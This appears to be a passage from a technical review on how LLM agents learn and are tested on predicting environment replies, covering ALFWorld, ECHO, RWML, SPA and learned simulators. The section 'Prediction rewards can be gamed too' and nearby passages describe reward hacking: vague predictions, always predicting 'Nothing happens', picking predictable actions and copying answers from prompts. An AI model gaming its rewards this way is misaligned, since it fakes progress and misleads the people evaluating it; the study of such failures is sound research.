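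The mix of transitions can change the overall score a great deal. Yu and colleagues found that 43.2% of the actions their base model took in ALFWorld were invalid. On questions drawn at random from those episodes, a model that always predicted that the action would fail would be right about 43% of the time. Scoring each kind of transition separately avoids this problem. In *WorldLLM* (2025), which tested predictions in a small text game, the true next state was among an unaided model's top three answers 100% of the time for one type of transition, 82% for another and 0% for the other four. An average over the six types would make the model look moderately good at predicting the whole game, when it could predict only two types of transition.

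### Grading a written prediction

The agent can write its prediction in free text, which a second model then judges. Che and colleagues define accuracy over N transitions as

PredAcc = (100/N) × Σ J_i

where J_i is 1 if the judge accepts prediction i and 0 otherwise. Their judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sees the task, the current observation, the action, the true reply and the prediction. Its instructions are to ignore wording and to excuse wrong guesses about anything that only the action could reveal. If the agent walks to a countertop, a prediction that lists the wrong objects there can pass, but one that has the agent open a drawer as well should fail.

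Even when a judge's mistakes are unbiased, they shrink the measured difference between agents. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct predictions and 10% of wrong ones. An agent that is right 40% of the time scores 0.40 × 95 + 0.60 × 10 = 44%, and one that is right 60% of the time scores 61%, so a real gap of 20 points is measured as 17. A judge that favours one checkpoint, for example because its answers are longer and more fluent, distorts the comparison more, and a larger test set won't correct this. People can check a sample of the judge's decisions to estimate how common such errors are. Che and colleagues used the same judge model to label a different behaviour, cases where an agent changed its decision about an action, and a review confirmed only 40 of 60 labels.

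Training against a judge makes the judge's errors worse. When Yu and colleagues used an LLM judge as the reward in prediction training, it sometimes rewarded "hacked" answers. Their main method instead compares embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a text means, and accepts a prediction that is close enough to the true reply. By this measure, accuracy on 512 unseen ALFWorld samples rose from 16.8% to 76.2%. Because the measure had also been the training reward, two annotators graded 100 predictions from each model without knowing which model had written them. They accepted 11% before training and 67% after, which confirms most of the improvement.

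The base model in that experiment was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which scored 45.75% in Che and colleagues' study. The two studies used different samples and different standards. The annotators required every detail needed for the task, while the judge excused details that the agent couldn't know. Accuracies from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model in the same game.

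Automatic text comparison avoids the judge but has its own serious faults. *MEMWM* (2026) points out that exact match gives no credit for a harmless paraphrase, while word overlap can give high marks to a false prediction. In its example, a clean mug is on the countertop and an apple is inside the closed fridge. A prediction that swaps the mug and the apple contains exactly the same words as the true description, so its word overlap is perfect. *MEMWM* instead extracts the facts from both texts and compares those. If the description contains five facts (the player's location, the two objects' places, the clean mug and the closed fridge), the swapped version gets three right and scores 0.6. But in ALFWorld a small LLM extracts the facts, and it can make errors too.

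### Measuring the probability of the true reply

A tester with access to the model's probabilities doesn't need it to write anything. The log-probability of the true next observation o', given the history h and action a, is

log P(o'|h,a) = Σ log p(w_k | h, a, w_1, …, w_(k−1))

where w_1, w_2 and so on are the tokens of the true reply. This is the only one of the three methods that properly tests knowledge of chance. Take again the faulty sink, which cleans a cloth 70% of the time. An agent that writes "the cloth is clean" is right in 70% of cases whether it believes the chance is 51% or 99%. The average log-probability, by contrast, is highest for an agent that believes 70%. It is −0.61 for that belief, −0.69 for 51% and −1.39 for 99%.

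That calculation assumes one fixed wording for each outcome. In practice, an agent may be 90% sure that the cloth will be clean but split that probability equally among a hundred ways of saying so. The environment's sentence then has a probability of 0.009 and a log-probability of −4.7. An agent that is only 50% sure but knows the exact sentence scores −0.7. Training on the environment's replies can therefore raise this score by teaching the agent their style, even if it learns nothing about what sinks do.

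Comparing the true reply with a false one in the same style removes much of the problem. Che and colleagues did this at 710 points in ALFWorld episodes, subtracting the log-probability of a mismatched observation from that of the true one. They supplied the marker that opens the answer, so the model scored each observation without first writing any reasoning. The comparison is also necessary because, as *WorldLLM* notes, a model can assign the true state a higher probability than before and still rank it below other possible states.

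### Forcing a choice

In a forced choice, the agent sees the true outcome and a false one, or the tester compares their scores directly. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the true outcome wins:

Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[ S(o'_true) > S(o'_false) ]

S is usually the log-probability, and the bracket equals 1 when the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%, so 75% could mean that an agent knows half the answers and guesses the rest.

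The false outcomes in this method are often too easy to reject. *R-WoM* (2025) took each false outcome from the same episode, choosing the observation with the most similar wording, and the models it tested generally scored above 75%. Similar wording makes the choice harder, but an observation from another moment may still contradict the current situation, and a model can then reject it without considering the action. *One Life to Learn* (2025) ranks the true state among altered copies. In an illustrative example, a player moves right, and the false state puts the player at a distant point on the map. The log-probabilities are −0.7 for the true state and −15.4 for the false one. A model can get this right just by knowing that players don't teleport, even if it doesn't know which way the command moves them.

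A better false outcome is the real result of a different action taken from the same state. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) uses such outcomes to test free-text predictions. The model describes the web page it expects, and a separate judge, which sees only this description, picks which of two real pages it matches. The exact wording doesn't matter, and a description that fits both pages can't reliably lead the judge to the right one. For models that work with images, *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (2025) also changes the previous state while keeping the action the same, which tests whether the model takes the starting state into account.

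An agent might still favour whichever outcome is more common or shorter to write. The tester can check for this by asking about both actions. At the closed microwave, the agent should prefer "the microwave is open" after the command to open it and "you arrive at the sink" after the command to go to the sink. An agent that always prefers the first reply gets half the questions right but never both in a pair.

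### How large a difference is convincing

In a hypothetical example, an agent answers the same 1,200 questions before and after policy RL, getting 540 right before (45%) and 600 right after (50%). The standard error of an accuracy p on N questions is √[p(1 − p)/N], which is about 1.44 percentage points for each score. If the two checkpoints had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(1.44² + 1.44²), or 2.04 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from about 1 to 9 points.

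Since both checkpoints answered the same questions, the tester can get a more precise estimate from the answers that changed. Suppose training corrected b = 150 answers and spoiled c = 90. The standard error of the difference is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/N] / N = √(240 − 3) / 1,200

or 1.28 points, which narrows the interval to between 2.5 and 7.5 points.

This interval is too narrow if many questions come from the same episode, because an agent that misunderstands one kitchen will get several related questions wrong. If the 1,200 questions come from 60 episodes with 20 questions each, and the changes within an episode have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error grows by a factor of √(1 + 19 × 0.1), or 1.7. The interval widens to between 0.7 and 9.3 points. A tester who doesn't know the correlation can resample whole episodes and recalculate the gain each time. Che and colleagues do the equivalent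 for their task results by resampling each task together with all 64 attempts at it.

None of these intervals accounts for chance in the training itself. An agent's random choices during training affect what it tries and learns, so a second run with a different random seed produces a different agent. Suppose the developer repeats policy RL with five seeds, and the agents score 50%, 44%, 47%, 53% and 46%. The average gain over the base model is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5 between runs. The 95% interval for the average gain is about −1.4 to 7.4 points. The first run alone seemed to show that policy RL improves prediction, but the interval from all five includes zero, so they don't establish an improvement. Testing each agent on more questions would not narrow the interval much, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between runs. Che and colleagues report no repeated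 training runs, so their intervals apply to the particular agents they trained, not to the training method.

### When an agent knows more than its score suggests

An agent can fail the probe and still know the dynamics. Policy RL usually rewards reasoning followed by a command, so an agent with enough of this training might respond with another command when asked for a prediction. Even models without such training can lose many points because they don't know the expected answer format. In the tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 gave the exact reply in ALFWorld only 35% of the time without examples, the lowest score of the seven commercial models, but 67% of the time with three examples in the prompt. Three examples are very unlikely to have taught it how a household works, so most of the gain probably came from seeing the format of a reply.

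Changing how an agent is trained can also lower its performance temporarily. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning agents to predict states slightly reduced their task success at first. After reinforcement learning, the same agents outperformed those that had skipped the fine-tuning. They had evidently kept their knowledge of the environment, though a test right after the fine-tuning could have suggested that they had lost it.

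The simplest remedies are to count unreadable answers separately and to put the same few examples in every checkpoint's prompt. Log-probabilities and forced choices also help, because they don't require a well-formed answer. Work on grammar and word prediction supports this. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compared models' probabilities with their answers to questions about language, and *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) argues that the extra demands of answering such questions can hide small models' abilities. The models tested are old and the tasks were not about environments, but the same problem could easily affect a small agent after narrow training.

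Another possibility is that the agent anticipates outcomes only while acting. The tester can then look for predictions it makes unprompted. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) identified the turns on which a model's reasoning explicitly predicted the environment's response, and compared each prediction with what happened next. On a set of command-line tasks, 69.9% of these predictions were correct before training on environment prediction and 78.3% after. This method tests the agent as it normally acts, but again only along its own path. The model makes predictions on only some turns and only about actions it is considering, so the two checkpoints may be predicting different things. A linear probe, which reads the agent's internal activations, doesn't need a stated prediction but is harder to interpret.

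Some agents **need to write out their reasoning** to succeed. *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?* had every checkpoint predict the next state directly, because one of its training methods had used no reasoning. This keeps the prompts the same but could disadvantage models that learned to reason first. Testing every checkpoint both with and without reasoning, under the same length limit, would show how large that disadvantage is. An agent that succeeds only with reasoning still has knowledge it can use without the simulator, though it may be working out the answer from common sense it had before training.

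If examples in the prompt aren't enough, the tester can briefly fine-tune every checkpoint on the prediction format. But the fine-tuning may itself teach the dynamics. The fine-tuned models in *From Word to World* have near-perfect scores, which shows how much fine-tuning can teach. If every checkpoint reaches 99% after fine-tuning, the tester can't tell which ones knew the dynamics beforehand. Examples in the prompt carry the same risk to a lesser degree, since one example of a sink cleaning a cloth answers every similar question.

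Every checkpoint therefore needs the same help before the gain is measured. In a hypothetical case, the base model scores 45% without examples and the policy-trained agent scores 40%, which suggests that reward training did harm. When both are given the same three examples, they score 58% and 61%, so the original deficit was probably a matter of format, and there may even be a small gain. Another way to separate format from knowledge is to train a control agent that is rewarded only for the form of its answers. Yu and colleagues did this, and the control agent's success on ALFWorld tasks rose only from 13.0% to 15.1%, compared with 32.6% after full prediction training. They measured task success, not prediction accuracy, but the result suggests that training on format alone teaches little about the environment.

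Examples that don't show the rule being tested are safer still. To test whether the agent understands sinks, a tester can use examples about doors and drawers, or examples from another game with replies in the same style. The tester can also repeat the test with one, three and ten examples. If the score jumps after the first example and then levels off, the agent probably only needed to see the format. If the score keeps climbing, that suggests the agent is learning the dynamics from the examples.

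## What happens to an agent's predictions under reward training and under prediction training?

Policy RL can change an agent's predictions only indirectly. The GRPO loss masks out the environment's replies, so training never compares them with what the agent would have predicted.

Predictions can still improve as a side effect of reward training. Agents usually write some reasoning before each command, and GRPO treats that reasoning as part of the action. If an agent writes "the microwave is closed, so I can't take the mug yet" and the attempt succeeds, training makes such forecasts more frequent, along with everything else the agent wrote in that attempt. The same weights produce both commands and predictions, so a change that improves the commands may improve the predictions too. It may also make them worse, because the reward doesn't depend on whether they are accurate.

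Neither effect occurs when all the attempts in a group fail, because every advantage is then zero. This is common when tasks are hard. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) trained agents that type commands into a terminal, read its output and succeed if the result passes a set of tests. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, often solved the task in fewer than 15% of its attempts. If an agent solves a task 5% of the time, all 16 attempts in a group will fail about 44% of the time.

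### Reward training at the command line

ECHO keeps the GRPO loss on the agent's actions and adds a second loss on the terminal's output:

L_ECHO = L_GRPO + λ L_Env

L_Env = −(1/|O|) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))

The sum runs over the tokens x_t of the terminal's output, and |O| is the total number of tokens in the environment's replies. If the agent gives an output token a probability of 0.5 before seeing it, that token adds 0.69 to the sum, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Minimising the loss therefore trains the agent to predict what the terminal printed, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

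The extra loss adds very little computation, because the model already computes these probabilities when it processes the attempt for GRPO. In a post about the project, Papailiopoulos and Shrivastava describe the change as simply no longer masking out the terminal's output. The method leaves out one kind of reply, the fixed warnings that appear when a command has the wrong format. The model memorised these within about 60 training steps and could learn little from them after that.

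Shrivastava and colleagues tested how well each agent predicted the terminal's output in 2,168 recorded episodes from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Because Qwen3-32B had chosen the commands, the test did not favour any agent's own habits. Each agent's score was its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability it gave each token of the output, so a lower score is better.

GRPO alone barely changed it. Yet GRPO had clearly made the agents better at their tasks. On 100 held-out tasks of the kind used in training, Qwen3-8B went from 34.2% to 54.9% and Qwen3-14B from 35.3% to 60.3%. With the added loss, cross-entropy fell sharply:

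| Test tasks | Qwen3-8B, without and with ECHO | Qwen3-14B, without and with ECHO |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks of the kind used in training | 0.29 → 0.07 | 0.24 → 0.07 |
| 71 tasks from other terminal benchmarks | 0.46 → 0.32 | 0.39 → 0.31 |
| 100 tasks from OpenThoughts-TBLite, a harder set | 0.35 → 0.25 | 0.30 → 0.23 |

A cross-entropy of 0.29 means the agent typically gave each correct token a probability of about 75%, and 0.07 means about 93%. Cross-entropy fell by more than 70% on familiar tasks but by only 20% to 30% on unfamiliar ones. Much of what the agents learned was evidently specific to the training tasks, though some of it transferred.

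Like other log-probability scores, these figures don't separate knowledge of consequences from knowledge of style. A comparison with mismatched outputs, like the one Che and colleagues made in ALFWorld, would show how much of the gain depends on the command.

An average over all tokens can also hide a small but important improvement. Suppose a command prints 50 tokens, and only one of them, "passed" or "failed", matters to the task. If GRPO raised the agent's probability for the correct word from 0.5 to 0.9, the average cross-entropy would fall by only 0.012, which would look like no change when agents start at 0.29. The result is good evidence that reward training did not make these agents better at predicting terminal output in general, but they may still have learned to predict the few details on which reward depended, as the theory of value equivalence would suggest.

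ECHO also improved task success, though the gains were less uniform than its headline figures. On TerminalBench-2.0, a public set of 89 difficult command-line tasks, Qwen3-8B solved 2.70% of tasks per attempt after GRPO and 5.17% after ECHO. For Qwen3-14B, the figures were 5.17% and 10.79%. Each task was attempted five times, so the smaller model had 23 successes instead of 12. Shrivastava and colleagues report a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points for each score. If the scores were independent, the 95% interval for the gain would be about −1.7 to 6.6 points for the smaller model and 1.5 to 9.8 points for the larger one. A third agent, which had first learned from about 15,000 expert demonstrations, scored about the same after either method (7.64% and 7.87%). These results don't establish whether the better predictions caused any of the gains.

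### Reward training in the household game

In ALFWorld, reward training seems to have made predictions worse. In *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, Xu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: the base model, one trained with policy RL, one trained on prediction, and one trained on prediction and then with policy RL. They measured how uncertain each version was about the true next observation in 512 held-out transitions.

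Prediction training reduced the uncertainty, while policy RL from the base model increased it. The agent trained first on prediction and then with policy RL kept most of the reduction. Policy RL alone raised average task success from 17.7% to 78.3%, so that agent became far better at the game but worse at predicting it. With prediction training first, average task success reached 84.4%.

It is not entirely clear what the researchers measured. They call it per-token entropy but also describe it as scored against the true reply, which would make it cross-entropy. Entropy measures only how unsure a model is. A model that gives one answer a probability of 90% and another 10% has an entropy of 0.33 whichever answer is right, but its cross-entropy is 0.11 if the likelier answer is right and 2.30 if it is wrong. The result is therefore about accuracy only if the researchers calculated cross-entropy,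 since a model that was confident but wrong would score well on entropy.

Differences in how predictions were tested may also explain why policy RL did harm in ALFWorld but not at the command line. Xu and colleagues asked for the next observation without any reasoning, which could have put an agent at a disadvantage just after policy RL. In the ECHO test, the researchers measured the probabilities that the agents assigned to the terminal's output where it normally appears, without asking them a question. Part of the decline in ALFWorld could therefore come from difficulty with the test format rather than lost knowledge.

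Another possible cause is that policy RL narrows what the agent experiences. In a single attempt at a task, the base model saw an average of 14.8 different observations and the agent after policy RL saw 8.1. Much of that difference reflects shorter episodes, since the trained agent needed fewer than half as many turns. Repeated attempts are more informative. Over three attempts at the same task, the base model saw 26.7 different observations. The agent after policy RL saw 10.3, only about two more than in one attempt, so it must have followed nearly the same path each time. The agent that also received prediction training saw 9.7 in one attempt and 13.9 in three. An agent that repeats one route has few chances to learn what other actions do, even if its training objective includes a prediction loss.

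Reward training left predictions unchanged in one of the two experiments and made them worse in the other. Both experiments used programmed environments and models with at most 14 billion parameters. A larger model that reasons at length before acting might make more use of its predictions, and reward training could then improve them.

### Why prediction training can survive policy training

Xu and colleagues looked for an explanation in the weights. Most of an LLM's weights are in matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training adds an update Δ to each matrix. A standard decomposition, the singular value decomposition, splits the update into simple parts:

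Δ = σ_1 u_1 v_1ᵀ + σ_2 u_2 v_2ᵀ + …

Each part responds to a pattern in its input, the **input direction** v, by adding a pattern to its output, the **output direction** u. For an input x, the part adds σ(v·x)u, where the number σ is the part's strength, so it adds a lot of u when x contains a lot of v.

Two updates can therefore respond to the same input but change the agent's output in different ways. In an invented example, both respond to a closed microwave with a mug inside. The update from prediction training could make the agent more likely to predict "Nothing happens" after "take mug", while the update from policy RL could make it more likely to choose the command "open microwave". The updates would share an input direction, but their output directions could be orthogonal, meaning that neither has a component along the other.

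To test for this pattern, the researchers removed parts of the update that policy RL had made after prediction training, then ran the altered agent in ALFWorld again. The table shows the results when they used the 500 strongest directions of the prediction update in each matrix.

| Part of the policy update that remained | In-domain success | Out-of-domain success |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 87.0% | 81.8% |
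| Everything outside the prediction update's output directions | 91.7% | 84.9% |
| Only what lay in those output directions | 60.4% | 56.8% |
| Only what lay in 500 random output directions | 50.3% | 49.5% |
| Everything outside the prediction update's input directions | 89.6% | 77.6% |
| Only what lay in those input directions | 83.6% | 79.7% |
| Only what lay in 500 random input directions | 42.7% | 39.6% |

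Policy RL evidently did not need the output directions that prediction training had used, since removing them did not hurt performance. These directions were only slightly more useful than random ones. The prediction update's input directions, however, were almost enough for good play on their own, and far better than random directions.

The agent could also succeed without those input directions, but only if it had received prediction training first. Removing them from an agent that had gone straight from the base model to policy RL lowered its success from 84.6% to 65.9% in-domain and from 71.9% to 66.2% out-of-domain. Policy RL alone therefore taught the agent to rely on many of the same input patterns as prediction training did, and policy RL after prediction training seems to have taught it to use additional ones.

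This could explain why later policy RL preserves most of the gain in prediction, because an update that writes to different output directions doesn't directly overwrite the earlier one. Xu and colleagues present the link as plausible but not proven. The results in the table measure only task success, so they show which parts of the update the agent needs for acting, but not how removing those parts affects its predictions.

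The geometry doesn't explain why policy RL increased the base model's uncertainty, since that update also avoided the output directions of prediction training. But the base model could already predict many replies using its pretrained weights, and an update can disturb those weights without touching the directions that prediction training would have used.

The researchers also compared the policy update made from the base model with the one made after prediction training. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means identical directions, the strongest output directions scored 0.04 and the strongest input directions scored 0.63. This suggests that policy RL responds to similar inputs in both cases but writes to different outputs. The scores were 0.04 and 0.81 for a newer model on τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark where the agent calls software tools and talks to a simulated customer.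 Removing parts of the update had much weaker effects there, partly because policy RL had improved that agent by only 5.6 points.

### Ways of training prediction

The prediction training in that study came from *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, in which Yu and colleagues applied GRPO to predictions instead of actions. Their method, RWML, first lets the model play and records each situation, action and next observation. The model then reads a situation and an action, writes some reasoning, and predicts the next observation ŝ. Its reward depends on how close the prediction is to the true observation s:

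r = 1 if d(ŝ, s) < τ, and 0 otherwise

d(ŝ, s) = 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s))

The embedding E(s) is a list of numbers that represents s. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. In ALFWorld, the threshold τ was 0.2, so a prediction received the reward if its cosine similarity to the true observation was above 0.8. The model made eight predictions for each transition, and GRPO scored them against one another.

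This design lets the model use its own words, but because it relies on GRPO, the model learns nothing from a transition when all eight predictions fail. ECHO's loss avoids this problem by comparing the agent's probabilities directly with the true text. The model also learns nothing when all eight predictions pass, which is one reason Yu and colleagues discarded most of the easy transitions before training.

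RWML improved prediction on τ²-Bench almost as much as in ALFWorld. The share of predictions that received full reward rose from 18.9% to 73.8%, and the share that human annotators accepted rose from 13% to 61%. However, the researchers replaced the contents of tool replies with a description of their structure, so that the model could not memorise customer records. For a customer lookup, the model had to predict only that the reply would contain a name and an identifier, not their values. About 40% of all replies came from language models playing the customer, so part of what the agent learned was how those models write.

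In one ALFWorld example, the agent had to put a knife on a side table, and the proposed action was to go to a countertop. After training, the model predicted that the countertop would hold a knife, a spoon, a bowl, a bottle and a fork. The real countertop had forks, spoons and bottles, but also sponges, mugs and a spatula, and it had two butter knives instead of the knife the agent needed. The method had taught the model roughly what countertops usually hold, but the model had no way to predict exactly what was on this one.

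#### Supervised training on the next state

A simpler approach is supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the true next observation word for word. The models in *From Word to World* became almost perfect predictors this way, but they only had to predict, not act. Learning to predict an environment can evidently make a model worse at acting in it. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned an agent on the same transitions they used for RWML, its average success in ALFWorld fell from 13.0% to 2.8%. The agent also lost about 10 points on a test of general knowledge, compared with about 2 points after RWML.

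SPA, the method in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, is designed to avoid this by teaching prediction and action together before policy RL. As the agent plays, it writes down what it thinks the current state is, a plan, a forecast of the next state and an action. The researchers then replace both state descriptions with the true ones, leave the plans and actions unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected text. The model therefore practises predicting just before it acts, as it will need to do later.

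The environments included Sokoban, where a player pushes boxes to marked squares, and FrozenLake, where a player crosses a grid without falling into holes. Reward training alone made agents less versatile in these games. In Sokoban, it raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's success rate on a single attempt from 16.3% to 25.6% but lowered its pass@8, the rate of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, from 47.3% to 34.0%. With SPA before reward training, the single-attempt rate was 59.8% and pass@8 was 69.5%.

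Not all of that gain came from learning to predict. SPA also adds the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals to the raw picture of the grid, which small language models read badly. In Sokoban, the coordinates raised single-attempt success after policy RL from 25.6% to 52.7%, and the fine-tuning stage added only another 7.1 points. In FrozenLake, the coordinates raised success only from 22.1% to 27.6%, and fine-tuning then raised it to 70.9%. The fine-tuning covers actions as well as states, so even this larger gain can't be credited entirely to prediction.

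The researchers say that SPA doesn't produce a general simulator. The model makes each prediction after writing a plan, and usually for an action it is about to take. It might therefore do badly on a prediction probe about actions it would avoid.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues addressed that gap in *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025). As Yu and colleagues describe it, the method starts with recordings of an expert. At each step, the model suggests alternatives to the expert's action, tries them in the environment and records what happens. In the version called implicit world modelling, the model then learns to predict the results of these alternatives and to imitate the expert. In a second version, self-reflection, a stronger LLM explains why the expert's action was better, and the model learns from that explanation. A model needs to see several actions from the same state to learn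 how the outcome depends on the action, and it can't get this from watching an expert alone.

The benefit of prediction training for task success is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues reported that implicit world modelling raised in-domain success in ALFWorld from 78.1% with imitation alone to 82.8%, and out-of-domain success from 64.1% to 70.3%. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison, the gains were only 0.7 and 0.5 points.

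#### Training both at once

Joint methods, such as ECHO and Wang and colleagues' EnvRL, train prediction during policy RL instead of beforehand. Xu and colleagues tried a similar combination on an agent already trained to predict. At each step of policy RL, they also trained it to predict 32 transitions from its latest attempts. In-domain success rose from 87.0% to 90.4%, while out-of-domain success fell from 81.8% to 79.5%.

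An advantage of joint training is that the agent gets new replies to predict as it learns to reach new situations. Prediction training beforehand uses transitions from a weaker agent, which may never have reached the later stages of a task.

But the two objectives can interfere with each other. In the SPA study, Chen and colleagues adapted VAGEN, a method that gives the agent extra reward during policy RL for correctly describing the current state and predicting the next one. With this extra reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct solved 44.5% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 52.7% with coordinates and task reward alone. In Sudoku, it solved none with the extra reward and 39.1% without it. They suggest that the extra reward distracted the agents from the task. In ECHO, the weight λ controls this risk. Values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked well, but at 0.1 the agents stopped improving at their tasks or got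 worse.

The 8.4-point gain in *Qwen-AgentWorld* was measured only on turns where the model stated a prediction without being asked, so it is not comparable with the much larger gains from RWML. If training made the model state fewer predictions it was unsure of, the share of correct predictions would rise even if the model knew no more than before.

### Prediction rewards can be gamed too

An agent can earn a prediction reward without learning the environment's dynamics, just as it can with a task reward. Yu and colleagues tried an LLM judge as the reward, but it gave high scores too easily, and task success suffered. Average task success in ALFWorld was 14.5% after training with a judge that answered yes or no and 3.6% with one that gave partial credit, compared with 32.6% for the embedding reward.

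Embeddings can have the same problem if the similarity threshold is too low. A vague sentence such as "you are now at the countertop and see some kitchen items" resembles many true observations. Xu and colleagues varied how similar a prediction had to be to the true observation to earn the reward. Average task success was 32.7% after training with a threshold of 0.8, but 18.2% at 0.9, where a good paraphrase may fail, and 10.2% at 0.5, well below the base model's 17.7%. They measured task success, not the predictions themselves, but Yu and colleagues warn that a low threshold encourages generic descriptions.

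The training data can also make one answer earn too much reward. So many of the base model's actions in ALFWorld were invalid that a model could earn a lot of reward by predicting "Nothing happens", without learning about any object in the house. When Yu and colleagues trained without filtering the transitions, task success fell to 2.9%. To check the cause, they repeated the comparison with scripted play that contained no invalid actions. In-domain success was then 22.0% without the filter and 26.5% with it, so the invalid actions had caused most of the fall.

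An agent that predicts the results of its own actions can make its predictions come true by choosing actions whose results are easy to predict. An agent rewarded for every correct forecast could check its inventory again and again. ECHO doesn't reward the agent for predictable results, since its prediction loss treats the commands as given. Even so, when the weight on the prediction loss, λ, was 0.2, some agents collapsed into behaviour that produced predictable but useless output. The heavily weighted loss had probably damaged the part of the network that chose useful commands.

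Shrivastava and colleagues saw a related problem when they switched off the task reward and trained an agent only on prediction. On difficult tasks, the agent often issued malformed commands or got stuck in loops, and it risked learning to predict its own failures. When they trained it only on attempts in which every command was valid, success rose by 10.0 points on one set of unfamiliar tasks and 5.2 on another, but fell by 3.9 on a third. These figures are the best changes during the extra training, so they probably overstate what a developer could expect.

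Finally, the prompt can contain the answer. In an ALFWorld example from Xu and colleagues, the model must predict what happens after "go to desk 1", and the prompt lists all currently valid commands. The model can tell whether the command will work by looking for it in the list, without knowing any preconditions. Similarly, a model rewarded for working out which action led to an observation could earn full reward by copying the action if it were still in its history. To prevent this, a developer has to remove the answer from the training prompts, and a tester has to remove it from the probe.

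## What does an agent pick up from a simulator that is itself learned?

Most of the experiments so far used programmed environments, whose replies are correct by definition. A learned simulator's replies can be wrong, so when an agent improves inside one, a tester also has to check whether the improvement carries over to the real environment, and whether any dynamics the agent has learned are those of the environment or of the simulator.

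### Training inside a simulator, step by step

In Simia-RL, o4-mini takes the place of the whole environment. One of its two settings is OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work with documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before any reinforcement learning, the agent learns from synthetic transcripts. Li and colleagues started from 76 recorded tasks that each involved one application, and had language models write about 30,000 new training samples. The models wrote the requests, the agent's reasoning and commands, and the environment's replies. The agent learned to reproduce only its own part.
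2. In the reinforcement learning stage, the agent reads a task and issues a command.
3. o4-mini receives the command, the task, the history so far and a list of valid actions. It returns a failure if the command isn't on the list, and otherwise writes a realistic result.
4. The agent reads the result and issues another command, until it finishes or runs out of turns.
5. o4-mini reads the whole transcript and gives a score of 1 or 0. Its instructions tell it not to rely on the agent's own claim to have finished.
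6. GRPO compares 16 attempts at the task and adjusts the agent's weights.

The OfficeBench prompt also has a slot for the task's data, so o4-mini doesn't have to invent every file. In the other setting, customer service for an airline and a shop, o4-mini simulates both the customer and the tools, working from a reference conversation. It reuses a tool result from that conversation if there is a relevant one, and otherwise makes up a reasonable one.

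Li and colleagues then tested the agents in the real benchmark, on tasks that involved more applications than those used in reinforcement learning. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Tasks with two applications | Tasks with three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Synthetic transcripts | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic transcripts, then RL in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
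| Synthetic transcripts, then RL in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the transcripts. The same was true in customer service, where imitation raised the model's average success from 14.7% to 40.1% and reinforcement learning added only 2.7 points.

Surprisingly, the simulator did better than the environment it imitates, though chance in training could account for a difference of this size. Li and colleagues suggest that the simulator gave more helpful feedback. In one example, when the agent tried to schedule an event, the real environment returned only a fixed failure message, while o4-mini's message identified an overlap with a lunch break. The agent could then correct the mistake and earn the reward.

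An explanation like this can help the agent learn and still be a bad prediction of the environment's reply, because the real environment would never have returned it. An agent that learned to expect explanations would do worse on a prediction probe that uses the real replies. And if o4-mini had invented the lunch break, the agent would have learned a rule that doesn't exist.

#### A simulator that sets the tasks

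A learned simulator can also write the tasks instead of the replies. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained one language model to write tasks for another. Each task comes with a way to check the answer, such as a reference answer or the correct tool call, and the agent earns reward for matching it. The simulator earns its own reward for setting tasks of the right difficulty:

R_env = exp(−β(p̂ − α)²)

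Here p̂ is the agent's success rate on a batch of tasks, α is the target rate, and β controls how quickly the reward falls as p̂ moves away from α. Guo and colleagues set α to 0.5. The agent learns most from tasks it solves about half the time, because the learning signal is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This product is 0.25 when p is 50% but only about 0.05 when p is 5%.

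Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B improved from 14.2% to 54.5% on ALFWorld and from 61.6% to 79.1% on API-Bank, a test of tool use. The ALFWorld score counts single steps, so it can't be compared with whole-task success rates elsewhere. The agent also trained on ordinary data, but the simulator's targeting seems to have helped, since the full method beat a version with an untrained task-writer by 12.3%.

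Guo and colleagues say their simulator doesn't predict state transitions. An agent can learn from it which answers count as correct, but not how actions change the environment. The simulator's errors are wrong answer keys, which its reward can't detect. If the agent solves all ten tasks in a batch but five of the keys are wrong, the measured success rate is 50% and the simulator earns the maximum reward. The gains on outside benchmarks suggest that wrong keys were not a dominant problem, but they don't rule that out.

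### Wrong replies, wrong scores and drift

In a system like Simia-RL, a wrong reply from the simulator can also make the score wrong. In the earlier example of a simulated airline that issues refunds without a booking number, the score is based only on the simulator's text, including the false confirmation given to the agent. Checking a real database would catch the error. Since the same model writes the replies and scores the agent, it will probably also rate its own false replies as plausible.

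A simulator's scores can be wrong even when its replies are right. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained a model to write plans for profiting from a set of regulations. Their simulator, Gemini-3-flash, lists the actions in each plan, works out their consequences under fixed rules and calculates a score. Human annotators checked these lists for 64 plans, with two people judging each one. They accepted the list in 89.8% of judgements, but both annotators accepted it for only 81.2% of plans. The rest of the calculation depends on the list, so a mistake there can make the score wrong.

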